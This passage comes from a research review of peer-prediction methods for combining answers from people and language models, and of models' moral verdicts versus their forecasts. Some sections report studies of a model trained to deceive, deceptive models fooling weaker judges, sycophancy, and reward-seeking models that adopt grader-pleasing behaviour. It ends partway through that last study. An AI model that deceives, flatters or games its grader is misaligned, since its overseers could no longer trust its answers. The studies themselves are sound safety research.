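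If there is no hidden truth behind the votes, false consensus can decide the result by itself. Suppose that 80 percent of people call an act wrong and 20 percent do not, and that each side overestimates its own share by 10 points. The majority predicts that 90 percent will say "wrong" and the minority predicts 70 percent, so the average prediction is

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86 percent

The actual share is 80 percent, so the SP rule chooses "not wrong". The rule chooses the minority's answer for any uneven split if both sides overestimate themselves by the same number of points, because the larger side makes more of the predictions. In this example, the majority's answer would win only if the minority overestimated its own share by more than 40 points. An experimenter who tried the rule on moral questions would therefore have to report each side's predictions separately, not just the average.

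For factual questions, the method of Martinie and colleagues gives more weight to people who expect to be in the minority, and Wilkening and colleagues found that this improved accuracy. However, these people are not necessarily more confident than the rest. In the survey of 33 people from MIT, those who knew that Philadelphia is not the capital expected most people to disagree with them, but were only about as confident as those who got it wrong.

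For moral questions, researchers would need a measure other than accuracy. They could compare two people who give the same verdict, one expecting to be in the minority and the other expecting most people to agree. If the one expecting to be in the minority knew more of the relevant facts, or changed her mind less often after hearing the other side's arguments, her prediction would be some evidence about the quality of her judgment. If the two did equally well, her prediction would show only that she had a different idea of what other people think.

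## Experiments with groups of language models

Language models are easier to survey than people, because a researcher can put thousands of questions to the same models and ask for a prediction each time. Several teams have tested the SP rule, BTS and other peer-prediction methods on language models, using questions with known answers. When used to combine the models' answers, these methods have rarely improved reliably on a simple majority vote. They have worked better as rewards for training a model not to lie or flatter.

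### Voting with predictions

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues ran the most direct test of the SP rule. They put yes-or-no questions to five open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model answered every question 25 times. In separate runs, they asked each model, "What percentage of language models will answer YES to this question?" To apply the SP rule, they compared the actual share of yes answers with the average prediction.

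The table shows how many models did better or worse under the SP rule than under a majority vote among their own 25 answers. One model has no results for common sense.

| Questions | Majority vote correct | SP better | Same | SP worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 expert-level questions | 9–29% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 factual questions | 61–80% | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 on common sense | 28–77% | 3 | 0 | 1 |
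| 100 on events after the models' training | 45–54% | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The SP rule won nine comparisons and lost nine. No difference was much above 6 points, and with so few questions, differences of that size could be chance. Pooling the answers of all five models didn't consistently help either. The rule should have helped most on the expert-level questions, because the majority was wrong on at least 71 percent of them, but it helped only one model.

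One reason may be that the predicted vote shares were too close to the actual ones, since the SP rule works only if respondents overestimate the vote for the wrong answer. If 80 percent of answers are "yes" and the average prediction is 79 or 81 percent, a one-point forecasting error decides the result. In the single-model comparisons, the predictions and votes were also mismatched, because the question was about language models in general but the votes came from one model answering repeatedly.

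*Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (Liu, ICML 2026) reports a test in which four models judged 871 code-review items. The SP rule and every version of BTS were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. A smaller test with 150 general-knowledge and science questions showed the same pattern.

The differences on code review were statistically significant, but they probably came from very few items. The reported p-value for the SP rule was 0.0078, which is what an exact test gives when two methods disagree on eight items and one of them is right on all eight. Eight items are 0.9 percent of 871, which fits the reported gap. So the predictions seem to have changed few verdicts, and mostly for the worse.

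BTS did improve calibration, the match between how confident a method is and how often it is right. Every version lowered the average mismatch by 21 to 32 percent compared with majority voting. According to Liu, the scores pull extreme confidence toward the middle, which reduces overconfidence but also loses some correct answers. Liu therefore recommends using BTS to estimate how far to trust a panel of models, and a plain vote to choose the answer.

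### Inferring predictions from past agreement

Ai and colleagues inferred their models' predictions of one another from how often their answers coincided, rather than asking for them. For example, they take all the questions on which model B chose option 1 and calculate the share on which model A chose it too. The SP calculation then treats this share as B's prediction of A when B chooses option 1. The method needs many questions but doesn't need an answer key.

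Their theorem compares how far the correct answer leads under each rule. Under the SP rule, the lead is the number of votes for the answer minus the number predicted. Under majority voting, it is the number of votes minus an equal share for each option. For two options and N models with accuracies x₁, x₂ and so on, the expected lead under majority voting exceeds the expected lead under the SP rule by

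Σ (2xᵢ − 1)(2xⱼ − 1)² / (2(N − 1))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different models. This can't be negative if every model does at least as well as guessing.

The paper shows why with an example in which two models are always right and two toss coins. A quarter of the time, both coin-tossers choose the wrong answer and the vote splits two to two. Each perfect model's answer predicts the other's with certainty, while a coin-tosser's answer predicts nothing, so it counts as a prediction of 1/2. Averaging these predictions over the other three models gives each perfect model an expected 2/3 of a vote for the correct answer and each coin-tosser 1/2, for a total of 2.33. The correct answer gets only 2 votes, fewer than expected, so the SP rule rejects it. In effect, the rule discounts the perfect models' agreement because it was predictable.

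Ai and colleagues propose an inverse rule, which uses the prediction each model would have made had it given the other answer. The perfect models then predict zero votes for the correct answer from each other, the predicted total falls to 1.67, and the correct answer wins because its 2 votes exceed that total. In this example, the SP rule is right 75 percent of the time, majority voting 87.5 percent, and the inverse rule 100 percent.

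They also use agreement to estimate each model's accuracy. If three models agree with one another on 82 percent of yes-or-no questions and with a fourth on 58 percent, and their errors are independent, these rates fit accuracies of 90 percent for the three and 60 percent for the fourth. The best weight for a model's vote is then log(x/(1 − x)), where x is its accuracy, which gives 2.20 for each of the three and 0.41 for the fourth.

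Ai and colleagues tried these methods on three datasets. UltraFeedback asks which of two chatbot replies is better, and MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam. The third, from the Indian non-profit ARMMAN, asks whether a particular woman will listen to the next automated message about maternal health. With four of the stronger models, including GPT-4o, the percentages of correct answers were:

| | Majority vote | SP | Inverse SP | Estimated weights | Best single model |
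|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| MMLU | 89.3 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| ARMMAN | 85.2 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

The inverse rule also beat majority voting in 46 of 48 tests with different combinations of models. The SP rule lost to majority voting with all 16 combinations on MMLU and with 12 on ARMMAN, but won with 15 on UltraFeedback. These losses are consistent with the theorem, which concerns the average lead and not the share of questions answered correctly.

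The theorem's assumptions seem to fit UltraFeedback badly. Under those assumptions, the SP rule and its inverse choose opposite answers whenever four models split two to two, so they should rarely both improve on breaking ties at random. Yet with one combination of models, both scored about 72.1 percent, against 69.9 for majority voting. One assumption is that models don't favor an option because of its position, but some did. On ARMMAN, GPT-3.5 chose the first option 76 percent of the time.

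### Why models make the same mistakes

On about one in eight of the MMLU questions, at least two of the four stronger models chose the same wrong option. On these questions, majority voting was right 17 percent of the time, the inverse rule 19 percent and the estimated weights 25 percent. So the new methods recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes.

Models also make the same mistakes when questions have no answer options. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark. When more than one model was wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53 percent of the time.

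Part of the explanation may be that models favor famous names. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, kept each question and its correct answer fixed and changed only how popular the wrong options were, measured by Wikipedia page views. For one question, the correct answer was Marie de' Medici, but an open model called DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose the better-known Marguerite of Valois. Two stronger models from 2025 were clearly affected:

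| Wrong options | Claude 4.5 Sonnet correct | Gemini 2.5 Pro correct |
|---|---|---|
| All less popular than the correct answer | 67.3% | 64.6% |
| Chosen at random | 65.1% | 62.8% |
| All more popular than the correct answer | 58.7% | 55.4% |

The evidence for smaller open models is weaker. Llama 3 8B was right 44.9 percent of the time when the wrong options were random and 45.5 percent when they were popular. Abdallah and colleagues also report a strong correlation between choosing a popular option and being wrong, but in the test with popular wrong options, every wrong option is more popular than the correct answer by design.

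Models that learn from overlapping text tend to find the same names familiar and make the same mistakes. Liu gives this as one reason BTS failed, because shared pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of text) breaks conditional independence. Suppose that four models are each wrong on 10 percent of yes-or-no questions. At least three of them will be wrong together on about 4 questions in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but on 100 in 1,000 if they all make the same errors.

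A preference for famous names also leads people to mistake Philadelphia for Pennsylvania's capital, but the SP rule can correct this error because a minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. Models with the same training are less likely to include such a minority, and even when one exists, it may be hard to identify. For 98.4 percent of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models was right, while their majority vote was right on 84 percent. The higher figure includes any question that only one model got right, even by a lucky guess.

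Liu also points out that language models are not strategic agents, and that the confidence they state comes from sampling text rather than from coherent beliefs. The small number of voters may matter too. With four voters, vote shares move in steps of 25 percentage points. A three-to-one majority loses under the SP rule whenever the average prediction for its answer is above 75 percent, which could well happen on easy questions. A test with many more models, or with models trained on separate text, would help distinguish the effect of shared training from that of the small panel.

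*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the ICML 2026 version of the paper by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, suggests treating agreement among models as a possible warning that a question needs checking by other means.

### Scoring whole answers

Qiu and colleagues had more success with their own scheme, in which an expert (Carol, in the earlier example) predicts one participant's answer before and after reading another's. With language models, each participant writes a full answer including its reasoning, typically 300 to 1,000 words, and the expert calculates the probability of the whole text. If one participant's text had a log probability of −300 before the expert read a second participant's answer and −280 afterwards, the second participant would receive a reward of 20, the increase. Each participant's final score is its average reward over all pairings. The researchers then train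 a model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each question over the lowest-scoring one.

In the main experiment, the researchers first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model deceptive by training it on 50,000 false answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, using scores from an expert with 135 million parameters. Four copies of Llama had written the answers, one of which had been told to deceive. This training restored most of the accuracy the model had lost. The researchers also tried the usual alternative, in which a judge model rates each answer directly. Even a judge with 7 billion parameters, about 50 times the size of the expert, provided a less effective reward.

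Peer prediction's advantage over judges grew with the difference in size between the participants and the model evaluating them. When deceptive participants were 5 to 20 times larger than the judge, the judge's ratings identified honest answers worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the answer alone gains little from an informant's testimony, so honest and lying informants earn similar scores. A juror who can't has to rely on the testimony, so good testimony helps more and bad testimony does more harm.

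A strong judge is still better than peer prediction when one is available. The correlation between peer prediction scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. These correlations are low partly because answers are either right or wrong while scores vary continuously, but this does not explain the negative one. Peer prediction also takes 20 to 80 GPU hours for the whole question set, compared with 10 to 30 for a judge.

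The training experiment succeeded even though its participants were copies of one model and so shared the same pretraining. The main reason is probably that its task was easier than the SP rule's. An honest copy of Llama can often give the answer that the deceptive copy withholds, so the score only has to identify which copy is withholding it. The SP rule has to find the correct answer when most honest models give a wrong one. Long answers also give an expert much more information than a "yes" or "no", and training on 120,000 pairs can succeed even if many of the scores are wrong, whereas a voting rule has to settle each question separately.

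If honest models all believe the same falsehood, peer prediction can reward them for stating it, because one model's answer helps predict the others'. The results by subject are consistent with this. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Shared misconceptions would produce a negative correlation, though Qiu and colleagues do not establish the cause of this one.

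### From "surprisingly likely" text to training rewards

The 2023 method of Goel, which looks for "surprisingly likely" responses in a single model's text, scores a response r to a question q by the ratio

P(r | q) / P(r | "?")

The numerator is the probability that the model gives the response after the question. The denominator is the probability that it gives the same response after a bare question mark, which measures how common the wording is in general. For example, a model may say "an apple" when asked which fruit Adam and Eve ate because people so often write it, although the Bible names no fruit. Suppose "an apple" is twice as likely after the question as after a question mark, and "the Bible does not specify" is six times as likely. The second response then has the higher ratio and is more surprisingly likely, even if the model gives the first more often.

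Goel tested this on TruthfulQA by having models choose from a list of right and wrong answers to each of its 817 questions. The gain over choosing the most probable text was up to 24 percentage points overall and 70 points in some categories. The study covered only questions with objectively correct answers.

Abdallah and colleagues use a similar correction, dividing each option's probability by an estimate of how much the option's popularity inflates that probability. Accuracy rose by up to 54 points where the wrong options were strongly popular. The test favors this correction because, in its most extreme version, the correct answer is always the least popular option.

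More recent work uses the full BTS, including predictions. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used it to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt the user's opinion. Each prompt combined a true-or-false question with a user's stated view. The model produced a group of responses to each prompt, and each response gave an answer and a prediction, from 0 to 100, of how the group would answer. The BTS score was the reward. After training, the model reversed 4 percent of its answers under pressure from a user, down from 23 percent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent. Training on the correct answers reduced sycophancy about as much, but BTS needed no answer key.

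Repeated answers from one model suit BTS here because the method is meant to find the model's own belief. Mytsyk and colleagues treat the answers as independent draws from that belief, which is the same for the whole group. They state that the belief need not be correct. The training therefore encourages the model to answer as it would without the pressure, and the higher accuracy shows that its unpressured answers to these questions were usually right.

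When the researchers removed the reward for accurate predictions, the benefit disappeared, probably because a model can then make any answer look surprisingly common by predicting few votes for it. But predictions may not be essential, because a related method that doesn't ask for them, the Peer Truth Serum, also reduced sycophancy. Both methods give a larger reward for a matching answer when that answer is rarer. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that this larger reward causes the benefit, though they compared only four methods on one dataset.

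### Questions without an answer key

None of these results shows that a group of models can find the right answer to a moral question. Every success was measured against an answer key, and the methods failed on some subjects for reasons that became clear only by checking the key. Of the subjects Qiu and colleagues tested, the humanities are probably the closest to moral questions, and the scores there were almost unrelated to accuracy.

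Ai and colleagues' weighting of votes could mislead on moral questions because it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. Suppose the three models that agree on 82 percent of questions are chatbots judging moral dilemmas. The method would give each of them more than five times the weight of the fourth. But the three may agree because their developers trained them to follow similar rules, and the fourth may be the only one to take account of something relevant. UltraFeedback comes closest to this problem, since its answer key records which reply somebody preferred. A high score there means the models matched those preferences, which they could do by judging the replies well or by predicting the choices of the people or systems that compared them.

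The work on sycophancy is more useful for the proposed test, which compares a model's own verdict on an act with a forecast. If a model adopts the view of whoever describes the dilemma, its answer is neither its own verdict nor a forecast of the raters' verdicts. Training with BTS might reduce that problem without anyone having to decide which moral answers are correct. Researchers could check this by having the supervisor describe the write-up in one prompt and her sister describe it in another, with the same facts in both, and counting how often the model's verdict changes. A stable verdict could still be a habit learned from raters, because BTS rewards a model for reporting its usual answer, wherever that answer came from.

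## Experiments that ask a language model for both its verdict and a forecast

Among experiments on moral questions, those on whistleblowing come closest to the proposed test. Researchers ask models whether it is right to report a crime and whether people do report it.

### Reporting a friend

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* built its prompts from a template. Somebody witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary, and the culprit turns out to be a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Each crime comes in four levels of severity. The frauds, for example, run from padding a travel expense by $20 to padding a department's travel budget by $20,000. The three crimes, three descriptions of each level of severity and three of each relationship give 27 versions of every combination, so the full set has

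3 questions × 4 levels of severity × 4 of closeness × 27 versions = 1,296 prompts

The study tested six models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Each model answered every prompt with yes or no and gave a reason. For each question, the study calculated the share of yes answers in each of the 16 combinations of severity and closeness.

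The models' verdicts hardly depended on who the culprit was. For every model, the median share of verdicts that called reporting the crime right was above 90 percent. The models' predictions of whether people would report it averaged about 50 percent and varied widely. They predicted that people would report serious crimes by strangers but not minor ones by relatives. Psychologists have found the same pattern in human witnesses.

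When the study asked models whether they report such crimes themselves, their answers followed their verdicts rather than their forecasts. On average, more than 90 percent of the answers were again yes. The question is an odd one for a chatbot, which will never see its best friend commit a burglary. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a usable answer to it only 82 percent of the time, compared with almost 100 percent for the other two questions. The study attributes unusable answers mainly to technical failures, but those should have affected all three questions equally.

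The models' reasons also differed. The study counted words from a dictionary that links vocabulary to moral concerns, and found more loyalty words, such as "betraying", when models predicted behaviour than when they judged what was right. The counts are crude because "family" counts as a loyalty word and "theft" as a fairness word, so merely restating the case affects the result. This is a bigger problem for comparing relatives with strangers than for comparing the three questions, which all use the same cases. A classifier that scores whole passages gave similar results.

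The difference between verdicts and predicted behaviour varies between models. The study also tested four versions of OLMo, an open model. One judged reporting right 84 percent of the time and predicted that people report 11 percent of the time. Another judged it right only 58 percent of the time but predicted that people report 75 percent of the time.

### What the annotators' answers suggest

The same model clearly answers the two questions differently. But the study never asked models to forecast people's verdicts, so the whole difference may be the ordinary one between what people ought to do and what they do.

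The study's check against human answers can't settle this, because it compares the models' predictions of behaviour with four annotators' judgments about whether each of 80 cases should be reported. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.94. The average error was about 0.25, ranging from 0.16 for o3-mini to 0.39 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some of that may not be error, since a model could be right that people report less often than they think they should. The study acknowledges that it has no human data on what people would do in its scenarios.

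The annotators' answers are more useful as evidence about the models' verdicts. All four agreed on 61 percent of the cases, and their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.53. Kappa is

(P − C) / (1 − C)

where P is the share of pairs of annotators who agree and C is the share that would agree by chance, given how common each answer is. When four people split three to one, half of the pairs still agree, so P was at most 0.61 + 0.39 × 0.5 = 0.805. For kappa to be 0.53, C could then be at most about 0.585. If a share q of all answers is "yes", C equals q² + (1 − q)², which reaches 0.585 when q is 0.71.

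So the annotators said that a case should be reported at most about 71 percent of the time, while the models called reporting right more than 90 percent of the time. The comparison is rough, because it compares 80 cases with the full set and the annotators were members of the research team. But it suggests that a model would be wrong to forecast that nearly everybody shares its verdict on these cases, so they are good cases on which to ask for a forecast.

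An earlier version of the work, *Mind the Gap*, appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. It used four questions:

- "Would you report it?"
- "Do you think I would report it?"
- "Would people in that position report it?"
- "Would you advise them to report it?"

Models answered yes more often when answering for themselves than when predicting what humans would do. The question about advice comes closest to asking for a moral verdict, although a model could judge reporting right and still advise a frightened witness against it. Again, none of the questions asks what people would call right.

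### The closest match to the proposed test

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported the difference between a model's moral verdicts and its forecasts of people's verdicts on the same cases, but Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the answers needed to calculate it. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* used 144 short moral scenarios that 727 Americans had rated from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). One of its prompts asks a model to rate a scenario itself and then to estimate the average rating that a sample of people would give. The model's own rating is V and its estimate is F, both on the same scale, and the average human rating is H.

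Dillion and colleagues used this prompt to reconstruct the spread of human ratings, and did not report how far the models' own ratings were from their forecasts. Anyone with the raw answers could calculate the difference in a few minutes. It would need to be interpreted with some caution, because each model gave its rating and then its forecast in the same reply, and may have used the rating as a starting point for the forecast. The wording also changed slightly, from "unethical or ethical" for the rating to "immoral or moral" for the forecast.

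When Mytsyk and colleagues used BTS to reduce sycophancy, the model predicted its own other responses rather than people's. In one group of responses, nearly all the answers were the same but the predictions still allowed for disagreement, so a model can be wrong even when it forecasts its own answers.

Outside morality, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared first-person answers with forecasts about another person. Models judged whether a reply in an online discussion would change the mind of whoever had started it, either in the first person or as an outside observer. The most extreme result came from Gemini 2.5 Flash:

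| | Wrongly judged persuasive | Wrongly judged unpersuasive | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 37.6% | 8.0% | 45.6% |
| Observer | 8.6% | 38.2% | 46.8% |

If these are shares of all the replies, the model judged replies persuasive 59 percentage points more often in the first person than as an observer. It must therefore have changed its answer on at least 59 percent of them, yet it was wrong almost equally often in both roles. A large difference between a model's two answers does not show that either is well informed. For moral questions, researchers can at least check the forecast against a survey.

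### How accurate the forecasts are

Dillion and colleagues report correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 between four models' answers and the average human ratings of the 144 scenarios. These correlations seem to describe verdicts rather than forecasts, because the prompt for a single rating is a question about how unethical or ethical the scenario is and doesn't mention other people. The paper nonetheless calls the answers predictions.

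A high correlation also doesn't rule out disagreement. GPT-5's ratings correlated at 0.97 with the human averages but typically differed from them by about one point on the nine-point scale (mean squared error 1.00). The averages of random halves of the human participants differed from each other by only 0.23 points. GPT-5 was not significantly harsher or more lenient than people overall, so its differences from them largely cancelled out across scenarios.

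To test forecasts, the team asked models directly about the distribution of human ratings. In one method, a model estimated the average and the standard deviation, and the researchers constructed a bell-shaped distribution from these. In another, it estimated the share of people who would choose each of the nine ratings. The researchers compared both methods with 500 repeated ratings by the same model. The table shows the error as total variation distance, where 0 is a perfect match:

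| | Repeated ratings | Average and standard deviation | Share for each rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Asking for a forecast roughly halved the error for GPT-5. Qwen3 estimated the nine shares poorly and gave usable ones for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, but it did much better when asked for only an average and a standard deviation. An experimenter who wants F as an average can therefore ask the simpler question, at least with weaker models.

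Dillion and colleagues also measured earth mover's distance, which accounts for how many points each misplaced answer has to move. It was 0.61 for GPT-5's estimated shares. The averages of two distributions can't differ by more than this distance, so the average implied by GPT-5's forecast was off by roughly 0.61 points at most on a typical scenario. This error looks smaller than the one-point difference for GPT-5's own ratings, which would mean that V and F were not always equal, though the comparison is inexact because the one-point figure gives extra weight to large errors.

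### Forecasts for named countries

For their other test, Dillion and colleagues used 38 questions about family values and gender roles from the International Social Survey Programme, which polls representative samples of adults. The programme published the data, which covered 32 countries, after the models' training had ended. The prompts named the country and the number of respondents, and asked for the average answer. On the 36 questions with fixed answer options, GPT-4.1's forecasts correlated at 0.60 with the real averages for each country, and Llama 3.3 70B's correlated at 0.50.

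These correlations are much lower than the ones for the moral scenarios, but that doesn't mean forecasting is harder than judging, because the models and questions were different. A high correlation is also easier to achieve when the scenarios include both very good and very bad acts. The typical error was about 0.66 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.58 for Llama, on scales such as 1 to 5. By this measure, Llama was slightly more accurate, despite its lower correlation.

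GPT-4.1 was most accurate for the United States, with a typical error of 0.5 points, and least accurate for Japan, with 0.9. A half-point gap between its verdict and its forecast would therefore mean little in either country unless the survey showed the forecast was right on that question. The models' stated confidence is a poor substitute for a survey. In forecasts of the average for all 32 countries together, higher confidence went with larger errors for GPT-4.1 and smaller errors for Llama.

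GPT-4.1 was more accurate when it estimated the shares of people giving each answer than when it answered 500 times as a randomly chosen participant. For all countries together, the total variation distance from the real shares was 0.13 for the estimates and 0.52 for the repeated answers. The researchers also had Llama play 500 real participants from each country, given their age, sex, education, religion and other details. Llama's error was 0.37 when it played participants and 0.24 when it estimated the shares directly. Its guesses about individual participants' answers had a correlation of only 0.28 with the real ones.

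### Forecasting what people think others think

The surprisingly popular rule needs people's predictions of one another's answers, and a researcher might hope to save money by having a model supply these too. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) tested something similar in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*. Worldwide, 69 percent of people say they would give 1 percent of their income to help address climate change, but people believe that only 43 percent would. Four models estimated the perceived share for 125 countries. Willingness to pay isn't a moral verdict, but the task has the same form as forecasting what raters think other raters will say.

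The table shows the average error in percentage points when the models knew only the country's name, and when they also knew what share of its people had said they were willing to pay:

| | Country name only | With surveyed willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 |

The extra information made Claude and Llama more accurate but GPT-4o mini and Gemini less accurate. Those two gave it too much weight, and their estimates of how willing people think others are were too close to people's real willingness. With all the study's background data, Claude estimated the average gap between real and perceived willingness at 27 points, close to the actual 29. GPT-4o mini estimated 15 and Gemini 14.

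This mistake could easily recur in a test of moral verdicts. If a prompt contains a number, such as the model's own rating of the act, the model's forecast of other people's answers may end up too close to that number. Asking for the verdict and the forecast in separate conversations would avoid that.

Even the smallest error, about 5 points, is too large for the surprisingly popular rule in close cases. Columbia's vote exceeded the predictions by only 5 points, so an error of that size could erase the surplus. Philadelphia's vote fell 10 points short, so the same error would not close the gap. The models were also less accurate for poorer countries and those with less internet access, where surveys are often scarce.

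### Questions that divide people

Several studies have found that models' answers match people's less well where people disagree. Russo and colleagues found this with repeated verdicts on everyday dilemmas. Across all the dilemmas, the average difference between models' and people's verdicts was 25 percentage points for the best GPT models, 28 for the Claude models and 22 for a panel of different models. On the most divided dilemmas, where models mostly said "acceptable", even the panel was off by about 30 points. Asking models to answer as forum members of various ages and genders didn't help.

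Repeated verdicts probably understate how well the models can predict human disagreement. When GPT-5 estimated the standard deviation of people's ratings in the study by Dillion and colleagues, its estimates correlated with the real values at 0.53, so it could predict moderately well which scenarios would divide people.

GPT-5 was less confident in its own ratings of scenarios on which people disagreed more (a correlation of −0.44), but its confidence had almost no relation to how far its rating was from the human average (−0.02). A model's stated uncertainty about whether an act is wrong may therefore reflect something that also divides people. An experimenter who used stated confidence to measure the strength of a model's own verdict could partly be measuring a forecast.

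The pattern also appears in economics. Gürdal and Torul (2026) compared 15 models with a panel of leading economists on 885 propositions and found that the models did systematically worse where the economists disagreed.

For the proposed test, evenly divided questions are the hardest to use. If 47 percent of people condemn an act, a forecast 5 points too high puts them in the majority, and a model that condemns the act will wrongly appear to expect most people to agree. Cases where a model rejects a view that a large majority holds are the most informative, because ordinary errors can't change which side the forecast shows as larger.

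A model's own verdict may differ from its forecast of human verdicts when the judgment is about loyalty. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) had models rate short descriptions of moral violations that people had already rated. Models were more severe than people about violations of care, fairness and liberty, and less severe about violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity, with the largest difference on loyalty. That study didn't ask for forecasts, but in the whistleblower study models readily cited loyalty to explain why people keep quiet. Models may therefore be able to forecast that people will condemn a disloyal act more strongly than the models themselves do.

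### Do forecasts lean towards the model's own answer?

If models show the false consensus effect, as people do, their forecasts will be too close to their verdicts. *People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) tested this on four models that are now very old. It used four stories from a classic 1977 experiment, in which students chose between two options and estimated how many people would make the same choice. The choices were whether to write a term paper alone or in a group, whether to sign a release in a supermarket, whether to pay or contest a speeding ticket that contains errors, and how to vote on funding for space research.

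Each model played 40 student characters, who differed in name, gender and cultural background. The researchers wanted to compare the forecasts of characters who had chosen different options, but the models' choices were too uniform. GPT-4 chose the same option for all 40 characters in three of the four stories. So the researchers supplied the choice themselves and asked only for the forecast. In the term-paper story, Claude 3 Opus estimated that 60 percent of people would work alone when its character had supposedly chosen to, and 40 percent when its character had supposedly chosen the group, a difference of 20 points. The table shows these differences, with those of the people in the 1977 experiment:

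| | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 | Mixtral | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Supermarket | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Speeding ticket | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Space research | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 17.2 |

On average, the models' forecasts moved by about 11 points and people's by 19. The effect was much less consistent in the models, and for each model it almost disappeared in at least one story.

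As with people, some movement is reasonable. Suppose someone knows as much about the question as if she had already seen n people choose. Under a standard Bayesian model, her estimate of the share who choose an option should be 1/(n + 1) higher if she learns that one more person chose it than if she learns that the person chose the opposite. A difference of 20 points then corresponds to having seen only four people. That might be reasonable for a new student, but a model trained on a large part of the internet should know more about students than that.

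The experiment shows that a choice mentioned in the prompt can change a forecast, which is not quite the same as showing that a model projects its own opinion onto others. Choi and colleagues report that the effect also appears when models choose freely, but they could check this only where the models' choices varied. A further experiment added an argument against the supplied choice before asking for the forecast. In the supermarket story, this changed Claude 3's difference from 25.5 points to −29.5, so its forecasts favoured the option its character had rejected. An irrelevant passage raised Llama 2's difference in the same story from 1 point to 37. These models' forecasts seem to have depended heavily on whatever text came before the question.

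Reasoning before answering sometimes reduced the effect. In the space story, GPT-4's difference fell from 20 points to almost zero when it reasoned step by step. But in the supermarket story, the difference rose from 8 points to 25 when it also reviewed its reasoning. Current models usually reason at length before they answer, so these figures may not apply to them. No comparable test of newer models appears to have been published.

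Such a lean would hide disagreement. Suppose that a forecast is otherwise accurate but moves a fraction c of the way from the raters' average towards the model's own verdict. Then

V − F = (1 − c)(V − H)

so if V is 90, H is 60 and c is one third, the forecast is 70 and the gap is 20 instead of 30. With yes/no questions, the lean can remove predicted disagreement altogether. If 42 percent of people condemn an act and a model that also condemns it forecasts 52 percent, the model seems to expect a majority on its side. A lean of this kind would therefore make predicted disagreement rarer than it should be, and its absence would be weak evidence that a model merely repeats what it expects raters to say.

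Researchers could test newer models without supplying the choice. They could find dilemmas on which the models give opposite verdicts, then ask each model to forecast the same group's answers. If one model condemns the supervisor's write-up and another accepts it, their forecasts of how many people would condemn it should be about equal, unless one model knows more about those people or a forecast leans towards the model's own verdict. If forecasts do lean that way, then across many such dilemmas and several models, the model that condemns an act would tend to forecast more condemnation than the model that accepts it.

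## Experiments that separate a model's answers from its judges' preferences

A model may call an act wrong and forecast that most people will disagree, but the difference between these answers doesn't show how the model arrived at either one. A stronger test is to change what the model believes its judges want and check whether its own verdict changes. If a model calls the supervisor's write-up wrong only because it expects raters to say so, it should change its verdict once it believes that raters approve.

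*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on models trained by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores each output and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The model may therefore learn to do whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers intend. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

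### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers changed those beliefs by training the models further on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and company memos, that treat a false claim about the grader's preference as true. Stating the preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement, or recognise a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI model acting on it, because the model being trained might simply imitate that behaviour.

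Early attempts changed only one party's preference, and they failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. Similarly, a model that starts to write code in the grader's preferred style may have inferred that users also want that style.

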